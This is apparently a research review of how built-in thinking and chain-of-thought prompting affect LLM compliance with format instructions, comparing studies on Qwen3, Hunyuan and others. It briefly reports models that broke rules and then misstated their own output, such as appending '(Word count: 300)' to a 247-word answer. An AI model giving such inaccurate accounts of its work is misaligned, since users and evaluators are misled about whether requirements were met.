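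Thinking did not consistently help or hurt JSON output across the five model sizes. JSON is also the hardest case to classify. One stray sentence outside the object makes the output invalid, so JSON resembles a precision constraint, which thinking should hurt. But its brackets must match from beginning to end, so it also resembles a planning constraint, which thinking should help. The mixed result is probably the most useful one in the classification for a developer whose program needs JSON, and it doesn't support a claim that thinking generally harms or generally improves format compliance.

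Instructions in the planning group can still be hard with thinking on, even though the group gains from it. In one case, Qwen3-4B had to write a rubric for evaluating an employee using the letter i fewer than six times. In its thinking trace, the model spelled out its planned headings letter by letter, wrongly counted an i in "Teamwork", and settled on a total of five. It then wrote a full rubric under those headings and added a note that the count was five, but the answer contained the letter 69 times.

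### The same groups in four Hunyuan models

The best evidence for the split comes from Tencent's Hunyuan model family. Senthil Kumar applied the same groups of instruction types he had formed on Qwen3 to four Hunyuan models, again with thinking on and off. The overall column below shows prompt-level strict accuracy, while each group column shows the average change in pass rate across that group's instruction types.

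| Model | Overall change (pp) | Planning (pp) | Precision (pp) | Neutral (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-1.8B | +1.66 | +20.1 | −9.6 | +4.1 |
| Hunyuan-4B | +3.33 | +16.0 | −5.3 | +1.6 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 0.00 | +10.6 | −9.2 | +1.6 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | +1.48 | +16.1 | −7.4 | +3.3 |

As in Qwen3, thinking raised scores for the planning group and lowered them for the precision group in all four models. Overall, it helped three of the models and made no net difference to the fourth. A study that reported only overall scores would have missed the shared pattern and concluded that thinking hurts Qwen3 and helps Hunyuan. Hunyuan's planning gains were larger and its neutral types also rose a little, and together these gains offset the precision losses.

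Turning thinking on left Hunyuan-7B's average IFEval score exactly unchanged, but 23.5% of the prompts switched between pass and fail. A team that checked only the average would miss these changes, even if its product depended on rules such as "no commas".

This result is hard to attribute to how the groups were formed, because Hunyuan played no part in forming them. However, both model families answered the same 541 prompts, so any quirks in the few prompts behind one instruction type would appear in both sets of results. Each group average also weights every type equally, regardless of how many prompts it has, and the planning group contains only five types. A large change in one type with few prompts could therefore noticeably move the planning average.

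### Do longer answers explain the precision losses?

The longer an answer is, the more opportunities a model has to break a rule that applies to every word. Suppose it slips on "no commas" with a probability of 0.1% per word, independently each time. An answer of n words then passes with probability 0.999ⁿ:

- 150 words: 0.999¹⁵⁰ ≈ 86%
- 220 words: 0.999²²⁰ ≈ 80%

The longer answer loses about six points even though the slip rate per word is no higher. That rate is invented, but the lengths are realistic for Qwen3-1.7B. Its median answer without thinking had 153 words, and thinking made its answers 67 words longer on average.

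The larger models lengthened their answers much less. At 14B the average increase was 11 words, which would cause a drop of less than one point at this slip rate. In every model except the smallest, the median answer got slightly shorter, so a minority of much longer answers must have raised the average.

Senthil Kumar tested the role of length by keeping only pairs in which the final answers with and without thinking had similar word counts. He tried three limits on how much the counts could differ.

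| Pairs kept | Share of all pairs | Planning (pp) | Precision (pp) | Neutral (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | +5.3 | −8.5 | +0.6 |
| Within 30% | 58% | +4.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Within 20% | 43% | +3.6 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| Within 10% | 24% | +4.7 | −2.3 | +1.9 |

The planning gain hardly changed, so thinking doesn't help only because longer answers reach a minimum more easily. The precision loss shrank to about a quarter of its original size. Senthil Kumar concludes that length explains much, but not all, of the loss, and he describes the matching as a robustness check, not a causal estimate.

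Even "explains" may be too strong, because breaking a rule can itself change the length of an answer. If the user asks for two separate responses and the model writes only one, the answer may be half as long. Matching by length would then discard the pair that contains this violation. The same could happen when a model skips a request to repeat the prompt.

Several precision constraints also apply to only one place in the answer, such as the closing phrase or the opening quotation mark, so extra words in the middle don't give the model more chances to break them. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that asking for shorter answers would recover three quarters of the precision loss. The matched pairs support only the narrower conclusion that thinking harms precision much less where it leaves the length of an answer roughly unchanged. Giving the model the same word limit in both modes would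 test the effect of length more directly.

### The developer's own scores have the opposite sign

Alibaba's developers ran IFEval on the same five models with thinking on and off, and also reported prompt-level strict accuracy. In their results, every model scored higher with thinking on.

| Model | Change in Senthil Kumar's test (pp) | Change in Alibaba's test (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −3.5 | +4.3 |
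| Qwen3-4B | −2.4 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.3 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.2 | +1.8 |

The two sets of scores most likely differ because Yang and colleagues let the model sample among likely tokens, while Senthil Kumar used greedy decoding. Qwen's official documentation warns against greedy decoding in thinking mode because it can degrade performance and cause endless repetition. The scores fit this warning: across model sizes, Senthil Kumar's are 6 to 8 points below those of Yang and colleagues with thinking off, and 9 to 14 points below with thinking on.

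Alibaba's comparison has its own flaw, because the developers changed the sampling settings along with the mode. With thinking off, they applied a strong penalty to tokens that had already appeared in the output, but for IFEval they applied no such penalty with thinking on. Such a penalty could plausibly make it harder to follow instructions that require repetition. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a report on a family of NVIDIA reasoning models, has a similar problem because its tests used sampling with reasoning on and greedy decoding with it off. Greedy decoding in both modes at least keeps the decoding method the same, even if it suits one mode badly.

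The endless repetition described in the warning could affect scoring, because a trace that loops until it reaches the output limit never gets to its closing marker. A program that deletes everything between the opening and closing markers would then delete nothing, and the checker may receive the unfinished trace as the answer. Senthil Kumar analyzes the traces for 3,868 instructions with a valid thinking trace, out of 4,170 across the five models. The missing 7% is larger than any of the net losses, so it matters how those outputs were scored.

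Long, unfinished traces could produce something like the planning and precision pattern, because a trace included in the scored text breaks instructions that ban something but helps the answer meet instructions that set a minimum.

Two of Senthil Kumar's own results make this unlikely to be the full explanation. First, an unfinished trace would also break "JSON only", but JSON showed no consistent loss. Second, the average answer length rose too little to allow for many stray traces. At 14B it rose by 11 words, which allows for only one or two extra 1,000-word passages per hundred answers, though there could be several times as many at 1.7B. The split between planning and precision is therefore probably real, but its size could change considerably under the recommended settings. Repeating the analysis with those settings would be the most useful next experiment.

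Yang and colleagues also report a result that fits poorly with the idea that thinking helps with planning constraints, which include total length. On Alibaba's internal test of creative writing to a target length, Qwen3-32B scored 73.5 with thinking and 87.3 without. But that test scores how close the text comes to the target, while IFEval's word limits usually set a minimum or maximum. Thinking may help a model meet a 300-word minimum without helping it write close to 300 words.

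### Evidence from other models and tasks

Nobody seems to have replicated the split between planning and precision on other model families or on a benchmark other than IFEval. Other studies that switch thinking on and off provide mixed evidence on parts of it.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests instructions that go against the conventions models learn in training. Models in the Qwen3 series scored consistently higher with thinking on, in both English and Chinese. The paper attributes this to the chance thinking gives a model to reconsider a trained habit before it answers. Thinking would then help with instructions that look easy to break, but the overall score combines format instructions with other kinds.

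A medical coding task comes closer to a fixed format. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), models assigned standard codes to German tumour diagnoses. For one of the coding systems, 18% of Qwen3-32B's answers were malformed with thinking on and 22% with it off. In some other cases, thinking produced more invalid answers. The four-point difference is weak evidence because the researchers ran the thinking mode on only 10% of the test data, as it took more than 100 times as long.

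Newer models may have fewer problems with simple JSON. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) gave models small tasks about the characters in a text and asked for a JSON object with a single field. They tested Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma4-31B with thinking on and off. With thinking on and four worked examples in the prompt, both models had a parse-error rate of 0.000, although the parser accepted small variations in form. Thinking still lowered Qwen3.6's accuracy on one task, recognising palindromes, from 95.2% to 88.6%, but the errors were wrong answers in parseable JSON.

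## Attention, reasoning length and other measured explanations

Researchers have measured four possible reasons why reasoning increases violations of some format instructions. The model may lose track of the rule, the reasoning trace may put too much text between the rule and the answer, the answer may grow longer, or the model may state the rule correctly but fail to follow it. Each explanation has some evidence, though often from one or two small models.

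### Constraint attention

When a language model generates a token, it draws on the earlier tokens to different degrees. Attention weights set these degrees and add up to 1 across all the tokens so far. The model has a stack of layers, each with several attention heads, and each head computes its own weights.

Li and colleagues used these weights to estimate how much a model draws on the format rules while it writes its answer:

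1. GPT-4o picked out the words in the prompt that state each constraint. The tokens of these words form the set C.
2. The model answered the prompt twice, once plainly and once with the CoT prompt.
3. For each layer, Li and colleagues averaged the attention that the answer gave to the tokens in C, over all heads, all tokens in C and all answer tokens. They left out the tokens of the reasoning trace, so both averages cover only the answer.
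4. They subtracted the CoT average from the plain one.

If a is the attention that head k gives to constraint token j while the model writes answer token t, the average for one layer is

β = (1 / (|A| × |C| × H)) × Σₜ Σⱼ Σₖ a(k, j, t),

where |A| is the number of answer tokens, |C| the number of constraint tokens and H the number of heads. The drop in constraint attention is Δβ = β(plain) − β(CoT). Li and colleagues report it layer by layer. They average over layers only in separate plots, which follow the attention from one generated token to the next.

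Here is an invented example with one layer, two heads, two constraint tokens ("no" and "commas") and two answer tokens:

| Run | Answer token | Head 1: "no", "commas" | Head 2: "no", "commas" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0.10, 0.06 | 0.06, 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Plain | 2 | 0.08, 0.04 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.04 |
| CoT | 1 | 0.05, 0.03 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.03 |
| CoT | 2 | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.00 | 0.01 |

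The plain run averages 0.05 and the CoT run 0.02, so the drop is 0.03.

In most cases, attention to the constraints was lower with CoT than without it. On average, the drop was larger when the CoT answer followed fewer instructions than the plain one, especially in the early and middle layers. When CoT did better, attention to the constraints often rose again as the answer began. The published plots come from two very small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which followed fewer than half of the IFEval instructions even without CoT. Li and colleagues call lower constraint attention "predictive" of failures caused by reasoning, but they report group averages, not how often the drop correctly predicts individual failures.

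A reasoning trace is almost certain to reduce attention to the rule, because attention adds up to 1 and the trace takes a share that would otherwise go to the prompt. If a model spread its attention evenly over 200 tokens, each would get 0.005. With a 300-token trace added, each would get 0.002, although the model would still treat the rule like any other text. Δβ also counts only attention to the rule's wording in the prompt. If the trace restates the rule and the model uses that copy while answering, Δβ goes up even though the model is using the rule.

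Answer length might explain why the drop was larger in the failures, which neither problem does. Later answer tokens have more text before them, so a long answer lowers the average. It also gives the model more chances to write a forbidden comma. Comparing answers of similar length would show whether attention helps explain the failures beyond the effect of length.

### Changing the attention

Attention weights are correlational evidence, so it helps to change them and measure the effect. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) does this with SpotLight, a method that raises the instructions' share of attention to between 9.1% and 10%, in every layer and head, whenever it is below 10%. All seven models tested then scored higher on IFEval, by 5 to 11 percentage points on prompt-level loose accuracy. With an extreme target for the attention share, the output became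 incoherent.

This is better evidence that attention to an instruction affects compliance, but the models answered without step-by-step reasoning. The starting scores are oddly low. Llama 3.1 70B followed 57% of the instructions before steering and 64% after it, but 85.6% in Li and colleagues' plain condition, on the same accuracy measure. Venkateswaran and Contractor had a language model rewrite the IFEval prompts to separate the rules from the request. If the rewriting made the rules easier to miss, SpotLight may mostly have offset that effect. A more direct test would raise constraint attention in a CoT run to the level of the plain run and check whether accuracy recovers.

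Attention to constraints can't serve as a general measure of how well a model is doing. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took problems that a model had already solved and added constraints that its own correct answer already met. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then solved only 85.0% of the multi-step questions it had got right before. Attention to the constraints was higher in the failed cases than in the successful ones, the opposite of Li and colleagues' pattern. Both results can be right, because failure in Qi and colleagues' study means a wrong solution, not a broken format. A model could attend closely to a word limit, respect it, and still get the problem wrong.

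### MathIF and the distance explanation

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, propose that a long reasoning trace may weaken an instruction's influence by pushing it further from the final answer. They built a benchmark, MathIF, to study format compliance on the kind of task that reasoning models are trained for.

MathIF has 420 prompts, each a mathematics problem with one, two or three added constraints (140 prompts of each kind). The problems range from primary-school word problems (GSM8K) to the AIME, a hard American competition. The 15 constraint types, such as using no commas or ending with an exact phrase, resemble IFEval's, and a program can check them all. Hard accuracy is the share of prompts in which the model satisfied every constraint. Soft accuracy gives partial credit, so an output that satisfies two of three constraints scores 0 for hard accuracy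 and 0.67 for soft accuracy. Fu and colleagues score the mathematics separately.

None of the 23 reasoning models did well. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached a hard accuracy of 50.71%, ahead of the larger Qwen3-32B at 43.81%.

Fu and colleagues first sorted each model's outputs into six groups by trace length. In the three models they show, both kinds of accuracy fell as traces grew longer. This is weak evidence for an effect of length, because problem difficulty could produce the same pattern. Qwen3-32B satisfied every constraint on 73% of the GSM8K prompts but only 18% of the AIME prompts, and competition problems generally need longer traces. Sorting by length would then mostly separate easy problems from hard ones. Outputs were also limited to 16,384 tokens, so a model that reaches the limit mid-trace cannot write the required closing phrase.

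They next lengthened the traces by adding the word "Wait" each time DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to stop reasoning, which makes the model continue. As the number of added "Waits" rose from 2 to 8, soft accuracy on the GSM8K prompts fell steadily. The problems stayed the same, so difficulty can't explain the trend. But "Wait" does more than add length. It can also make the model reconsider what it has just decided, which could include a good plan for the format. The technique is usually meant to improve answers, but Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul found in *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?* that it helps only in some cases.

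For the remaining length test, Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train more copies of the same 1.5B model, rewarding correct answers and setting different limits on output length. An attempt that exceeded its limit earned no reward, which pushed the model towards shorter traces.

| Output limit in training | Hard accuracy (%) | Soft accuracy (%) | Mathematics score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
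| No further training | 17.14 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

The mathematics score is an average over five tests without format constraints. Soft accuracy falls consistently as the token limit rises, but hard accuracy goes up slightly between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. Fu and colleagues describe a consistent fall in both. Hard accuracy ranges from 60 to 80 of 420 prompts, and if these were independent samples, a gap that wide would arise by chance about once in sixteen tries.

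The 1,000-token training limit could raise compliance in two ways even if distance has no effect. The model can earn rewards only on problems it solves within that limit, so it learns from easier problems. It also learns to stop early, so it reaches the 16,384-token test limit less often and finishes more answers.

Training on long reasoning may itself weaken compliance. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate long traces from a stronger model, its hard accuracy on MathIF fell from 15.95% to 7.86%. The trained model presumably writes longer traces too, so this comparison can't show whether the drop comes from the longer traces or from other changes the training made to the model.

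### The dispute over reasoning length

Li and colleagues looked for the same effect on IFEval and found almost none. For each of 13 models, they computed the Pearson correlation, r, between the length of the trace on each prompt and the change in score from the plain run to the CoT run. The values lay between −0.18 and +0.15, on a scale from −1 to +1 where 0 means no linear relation. They conclude that length has no meaningful relation to how well reasoning works.

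Senthil Kumar found equally weak correlations between trace length and passing. With built-in thinking on, they were −0.10 for planning constraints, +0.18 for precision constraints and +0.02 for neutral ones. The precision figure fits poorly with the distance explanation, because thinking harms performance on these constraints, yet longer traces went with slightly more passes. However, the figure pools five model sizes. If the larger models both wrote longer traces and passed more often, it would be positive even if length made no difference within any one model.

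The findings of Li and colleagues and Fu and colleagues partly agree. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the one model for which both studies report length results, both find that longer traces go with worse compliance on simple constraints. Fu and colleagues pushed this model into longer reasoning. Li and colleagues report a correlation of −0.176 for it, their most negative on IFEval. With 541 prompts, chance would rarely produce a value so far from zero. Their next most negative, −0.161, is for the 7B model that DeepSeek trained in the same way. The relation is still weak, because a correlation of −0.176 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the score change, and on ComplexBench it disappears (+0.033).

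The studies also cover reasoning traces of different lengths. The traces that Li and colleagues print are mostly a paragraph or a short list, while MathIF allows thousands of tokens. A flat relation among short traces is weak evidence about what happens after 10,000 tokens.

Forcing a model to reason for longer tests how the extra length affects its response to a given prompt. Observing traces at their natural length shows only whether the prompts that received long traces are also the ones that fail, and a third factor can easily produce that correlation. Length can look harmful because a difficult prompt caused both a long trace and a violation, or useful because the model used extra tokens to check a rule and then followed it. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers often come with longer traces than correct ones, and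 that models often reason at length about simple problems and too little about complex ones.

Unfinished outputs also distort natural comparisons. In Dai and Fan's counting test, most of the longest traces hit the token cap and ended without a number. When the model did give a number for rows too long for it to count reliably, wrong answers had only slightly longer traces than correct ones (medians of about 2,700 and 2,100 tokens). Most of the apparent link between length and failure therefore comes from replies that never finished.

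Forcing a model to reason longer is the right kind of test for the distance explanation, and the results suggest some harm. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* offers general support, reporting tasks on which extending a model's reasoning lowers its accuracy, including deductions that require keeping track of constraints. However, the tasks were built to show this effect, and the constraints are part of the puzzles rather than requirements on the answer's format. For format instructions, the evidence from forced length is limited to one 1.5B model and one disruptive word. Replacing the trace with neutral text of the same length would test distance much more cleanly, since it adds tokens without adding doubt or new plans.

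### Traces that mention the rule

If models broke rules because they had forgotten them, they should comply more often when their reasoning traces discuss the rule. Senthil Kumar tested this on the five Qwen3 models. He cut each trace into overlapping passages and scored each passage against a description of the constraint, using a cross-encoder, a small model that processes two texts together and rates how relevant one is to the other. A trace's relevance is its highest passage score. As a check, he swapped in constraints from other prompts, and the true constraint scored higher in 49 of 50 cases.

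| Constraint group | Mean relevance | Correlation with passing |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1.1 | +0.02 |
| Precision | 0.3 | −0.05 |
| Neutral | 1.8 | +0.15 |

The relevance scores have no natural unit, so they only allow comparisons. For planning constraints, how clearly a trace addressed the rule barely predicts whether the answer followed it. Planning answers that thinking made non-compliant had the most relevant traces, with a mean score of 2.82, against 1.28 for those it made compliant. The first group has only 39 answers, so the exact difference means little, but the result is hard to reconcile with models forgetting the rule.

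Senthil Kumar uses the term "execution gap" for cases where the model states the rule and then fails to follow it. In one of his examples, a user asked for two poems about dyed hair totaling at least 300 words. Qwen3-1.7B planned in its trace to write at least 150 words for each poem, which would have been enough, but it wrote 247 words in total and added "(Word count: 300)" at the end. This example shows the gap more clearly than the employee rubric, where the plan was already wrong.

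The relevance score measures whether a trace discusses the rule, but not how well, so a trace that miscounts letters at length can score very high. For precision constraints, the result also depends on the measure. When Senthil Kumar compared separate numerical summaries of the trace and the rule instead, the correlation with passing changed from −0.05 to +0.21. Traces that deal with a precision rule are associated with slightly more violations on the first measure and fewer on the second, so it is unclear from these figures whether thinking about a comma ban helps a model avoid commas.

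The execution gap is therefore best documented for planning constraints, where thinking improves compliance overall. It can explain why the improvement isn't bigger, but the harm that needs explaining is in the precision group.

### Copying activations between runs

Senthil Kumar's other internal test, activation patching, directly changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token in each layer. The test copies some activations from a run that passed into a run that failed, then checks whether the failing run now passes. If it does, the copied activations presumably carried something that affected the result.

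In four Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 14B, he took constraints whose result changed when thinking was switched on. For planning constraints, he copied activations from the passing run with thinking into the failing run without it, and for precision constraints he copied them in the other direction. Each patch replaced the output of one component in one layer, only at the prompt tokens. The model then generated a whole new response, which the IFEval checker scored.

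| Group | Changed results tested | Restored by at least one patch | Share of patches that worked, where any did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 59 | 31% | 77% |
| Precision | 156 | 52% | 78% |

Senthil Kumar infers that the information needed for precision constraints is more often present once the model has processed the prompt, while gains on planning constraints depend more on computation during the reasoning trace. This would make sense, since a model must work out how to meet a word count but not how to avoid commas.

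This reading has a serious problem, which follows from his own description of the prompts. Qwen3's switch only adds an empty thinking block at the start of the reply, so the two modes share all the text before it. He copied activations only from that shared text. The model computes each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it, so the patch should have replaced the activations with identical ones, apart from rounding.

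If so, the restored answers probably come from running the model again. Tiny rounding differences can change one token, and everything after it may then change. Other results fit this explanation. Patches to the attention components and to the other main component of each layer worked about equally often, within 1.2 points, and the choice of layer made little difference. In cases where any patch worked, more than three quarters of the patches did. Patches that carried real information would more likely succeed in some layers and fail in others.

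Rerun noise could even produce the gap between the groups. The precision reruns had thinking on, so the model generated a whole trace before the answer, which gave the text many more points at which to diverge than in the planning reruns, where thinking was off. Repeating each failing run without a patch would show how many results change on their own, but Senthil Kumar reports no such control. Without that control, the 52% and 31% shouldn't count as evidence about where a model stores a rule. They may instead show that many precision violations are borderline and disappear when the same model answers the same prompt again.

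### Which explanations survive

Simple forgetting is the weakest of the four explanations, because models often write the rule down and break it anyway, as Claude did with the comma in the hotel advertisement. The rule may still lose its influence by the time the model answers. In roughly half of Senthil Kumar's traces, the passage most relevant to the rule came in the first third, leaving most of the trace for that influence to fade. The drop in constraint attention would fit this account if it persisted after controlling for the length of the trace and the answer.

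The distance between a rule and the answer can't be the general explanation for how reasoning affects compliance. A reasoning trace adds the same amount of text between the answer and every rule in the prompt, yet reasoning improves compliance with planning constraints and lowers it for precision constraints. Distance may still matter when a trace runs to thousands of tokens. Repeating the constraint at the end of the trace raised compliance on MathIF, though a reminder could help at any distance.

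Longer answers are the best-supported partial explanation, because the precision loss in Qwen3 shrank to about a quarter when the paired answers were similar in length. Length can't explain the loss that remained.

The individual cases best match a failure to carry out a stated rule. But this doesn't explain why reasoning would make that failure more likely, since a model that answers directly has to carry out the same rule.

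## Fixed and open-ended instructions compared

Reasoning gives a model more material it could add to an answer, such as background, alternatives, caveats or an explanation of its choice. Open-ended instructions allow most of these additions, while fixed ones allow very few. If some of this material reaches the final answer, reasoning should cause more violations of fixed instructions than of open-ended ones. This argument is plausible, but most of the available evidence tests only part of it, and much of that evidence measures accuracy instead of format compliance.

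### One café, two requests

Suppose a user asks a model to "suggest names for a café". The model reasons that warm, short names work well and that some names may be taken, then answers:

```
Short names that suggest warmth suit a café best.
The Copper Kettle (easy to picture)
Morning Table
Steam and Crumb
The Daily Grind (common, so check that it's free)
```

This answer follows the instruction, and the user may welcome the remarks. The same remarks would violate the instruction "output exactly three names, one per line, nothing else".

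| Addition | "Suggest names for a café" | "Exactly three names, one per line, nothing else" |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | fits | violation |
| Remark after a name | fits | violation |
| Fourth name | fits | violation |

The answer would still fail under loose scoring, because removing the first and last lines leaves the remark about the Copper Kettle along with the three names.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the argument's assumptions. Suppose a model considers two additions without reasoning and six with it, and includes each with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. Suppose also that 95% of possible additions would violate the fixed instruction and 5% would violate the open-ended one. The chance of a compliant answer is then 0.905ⁿ for the fixed instruction and 0.995ⁿ for the open-ended one, where n is the number of additions considered.

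| Instruction | Two additions considered | Six additions considered |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 82% | 55% |
| Open-ended | 99% | 97% |

The drop from 82% to 55% depends on the model being just as likely to include each addition after reasoning as before. But reasoning can also restate the rule, which could make each addition less likely. If the probability of including each one fell from 10% to 3%, compliance with the fixed instruction would be 84%, slightly better than without reasoning. The argument therefore depends on whether the extra material produced by reasoning outweighs any improvement in the model's choice of what to leave out. The answer may well differ between fixed instructions, as Senthil Kumar's split between planning and precision constraints suggests.

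Comparing violation rates is also slightly biased against fixed instructions, because an open-ended instruction such as "suggest names for a café" is almost impossible to violate. Its violation rate will stay near zero with or without reasoning. A more useful measure for open-ended instructions is whether reasoning improves the answer, which a human or a model has to judge. A rise in a judge's preference cannot be compared directly with a fall in a pass rate, because they are on different scales.

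### The same solutions at 3% and 87%

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a case in which the same reasoned answers pass or fail depending on how strict the format is. They gave models GSM8K problems after worked examples that ended with four hash signs and the answer. One scoring method accepted only that ending. The other asked the model to restate its final answer as a single number.

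With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 3.0% under the strict method and 86.9% under the lenient one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 10.6% and 78.0%. Each model's two scores are for the same solutions, so the whole gap comes from how the answers were formatted.

The models had to infer the required ending from a single example, so these failures did not violate an explicit instruction. When Pushkin and colleagues stated the format in the prompt, Qwen's rate of invalid answers under the strict method fell from 96.5% to 0.7%, even though the examples still contained step-by-step solutions.

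This is a problem for the simplest version of the argument, because here a model reasoned and still followed an exact format almost perfectly. It could probably do both because the format fixes only the ending and allows any amount of text before it, whereas "nothing else" rules out that text. When predicting whether reasoning will cause violations, the first thing to check is probably whether the instruction covers the whole output or only one place in it.

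### Code generation with a shorter and a longer prompt

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* that CoT prompting for code generation helped one model less when the prompt was more explicit. They suggest that CoT is most useful when a prompt leaves room for interpretation. If so, CoT might also help more with open-ended format instructions than with fixed ones.

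The experiment tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on the 210 Python problems in the MHPP benchmark. Without CoT, the prompt required exactly one block of code and no explanation. With CoT, it required a section headed "Pseudocode:" followed by exactly one block of code. A longer version of each prompt also warned that the problem description might contain noise, such as swapped letters or synonyms, and told the model to infer the intended behaviour.

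The table gives the share of problems for which at least one program passed the tests, first without CoT and then with it.

| Prompt | Temperature | One attempt (%) | Change (pp) | Ten attempts (%) | Change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 0.5 | 26.2 → 27.6 | +1.4 | 36.2 → 43.8 | +7.6 |
| Shorter | 1.0 | 21.0 → 25.2 | +4.2 | 35.7 → 44.3 | +8.6 |
| Longer | 0.5 | 32.4 → 31.0 | −1.4 | 41.4 → 43.3 | +1.9 |
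| Longer | 1.0 | 27.1 → 29.0 | +1.9 | 45.7 → 44.8 | −0.9 |

At temperature 0.5, CoT raised first-attempt success under the shorter prompt and lowered it under the longer one. But each change was three problems out of 210, and at temperature 1.0 CoT helped under both prompts. The table better supports the weaker claim that CoT helped less under the longer prompt in every comparison. With ten attempts, the longer prompt hardly changed the scores with CoT but raised those without it by 5 to 10 points.

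It is hard to draw conclusions about fixed and open-ended instructions from this comparison. The format requirement was equally strict in the shorter and longer prompts. The added text didn't make the tasks more explicit, because it warned about noise that these problem descriptions did not contain. It isn't clear why such a warning would help.

The outcome also doesn't measure format compliance. The tests check whether a program works, so a reply with one correctly formatted block of faulty code counts as a failure. A separate security scan provides weak evidence about format compliance. For tasks without noise, it covered 2,100 generated files without CoT and 2,051 with it. If the missing 49 were replies without usable code, about 2% of the CoT replies failed in that way.

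CoT also lowered first-attempt success on MHPP for two OpenAI models, from 21.9% to 17.6% for GPT-5-nano and from 55.2% to 49.0% for GPT-5-mini. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models already plan internally, so a written plan only adds opportunities for mistakes. That may be right, but they don't compare the shorter and longer prompts for either model. With CoT, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B lost 3.8 points on MHPP but gained 3.0 on a benchmark with longer, more realistic task descriptions.

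Across all paired results, the difference between CoT and direct answers was not significant (p = 0.705). Liu and colleagues nevertheless reject the hypothesis of no difference, because the effects vary between models. The result doesn't justify that rejection, though it also doesn't show that CoT leaves every model unaffected, since gains and losses can cancel out in this kind of test.

### Wrong programs or unusable output?

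In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what goes wrong when CoT hurts. They compared a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with a version further trained to follow instructions. Their CoT prompt was a single comment above the task, "# Think step by step before implementing".

On the 164 programming problems of the HumanEval benchmark, this comment raised the success rate of the Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B base model from 9.8% to 23.2% (+13.4 pp) but lowered the instruction-tuned version's rate from 64.6% to 49.4% (−15.2 pp). The success rates of the larger instruction-tuned versions, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, did not change significantly (−0.6 and +2.4 pp).

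With the comment, the small instruction-tuned model's average output grew from 227 to 339 tokens, which is consistent with the argument about additions. The limit was 512 tokens, and the share of outputs that reached it without a complete block of code rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. All of those outputs failed. Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that they account for about 5 points, or a third, of the loss.

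Most of the loss therefore came from outputs that finished in time, whose success rate fell from 66.7% to 52.3%. Many of these outputs presumably contained wrong programs, but the figures don't separate those from replies that ended without usable code. The split between finished and cut-off outputs is also approximate, because their figures imply a total loss of about 18 points instead of 15.

Two details make it doubtful that reasoning itself caused the harm. First, the comment shortened the base model's average output from 317 to 253 tokens, so a request to reason doesn't always produce more text. Second, the effect depended on the wording. On a held-out half of the problems, the instruction-tuned model solved 47.6% with no comment, 34.1% with "Think step by step before implementing" and 48.8% with "Plan your solution before coding". Both comments ask for thought before code, but only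 the first lowered the score. The gap between them is 12 of 82 problems, which is large enough to take seriously.

### Training a model to think before it answers

Some of the best evidence that reasoning can help with open-ended instructions comes from *Thinking LLMs* (2024), a study from Meta, Berkeley and New York University. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model that lost 16 points on IFEval under Li and colleagues' CoT prompt. They trained it to write useful thoughts before its answers:

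1. A prompt told the model to write its thoughts and then its response, with a fixed phrase or marker between them.
2. The model produced eight outputs for each of 5,000 instructions.
3. A judge model scored the responses without seeing the thoughts.
4. Training made outputs like the best one more likely and outputs like the worst one less likely, thoughts included.
5. The researchers repeated this for up to four rounds.

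They also trained a comparison model the same way but without thoughts. This comparison is essential because the training itself improved the answers far more than the thoughts did.

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the two main tests, consist of general requests. Their scores are win rates, or how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer.

| Model | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
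|---|---|---|
| Original, direct answers | 24.9 | 20.6 |
| Original, told to write thoughts first | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| Trained, direct answers | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| Trained, thoughts first | 52.5 | 37.3 |

After training, the thinking model led by about 4 points on both tests. Before training, asking for thoughts lowered both scores by 6 to 8 points, so an open-ended request is not enough to make reasoning helpful. Writing thoughts first also shortened the original model's responses to the training prompts, from an average of 2,878 characters to 1,717. The café argument is based on the opposite assumption, that thoughts make responses longer, although a shorter answer can still contain an unwanted remark.

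The 4-point lead is also less reliable than it looks because it comes from the best of several training set-ups. In another set-up, the thinking model scored 24.3% on Arena-Hard after the fourth round, compared with the direct model's 33.2%.

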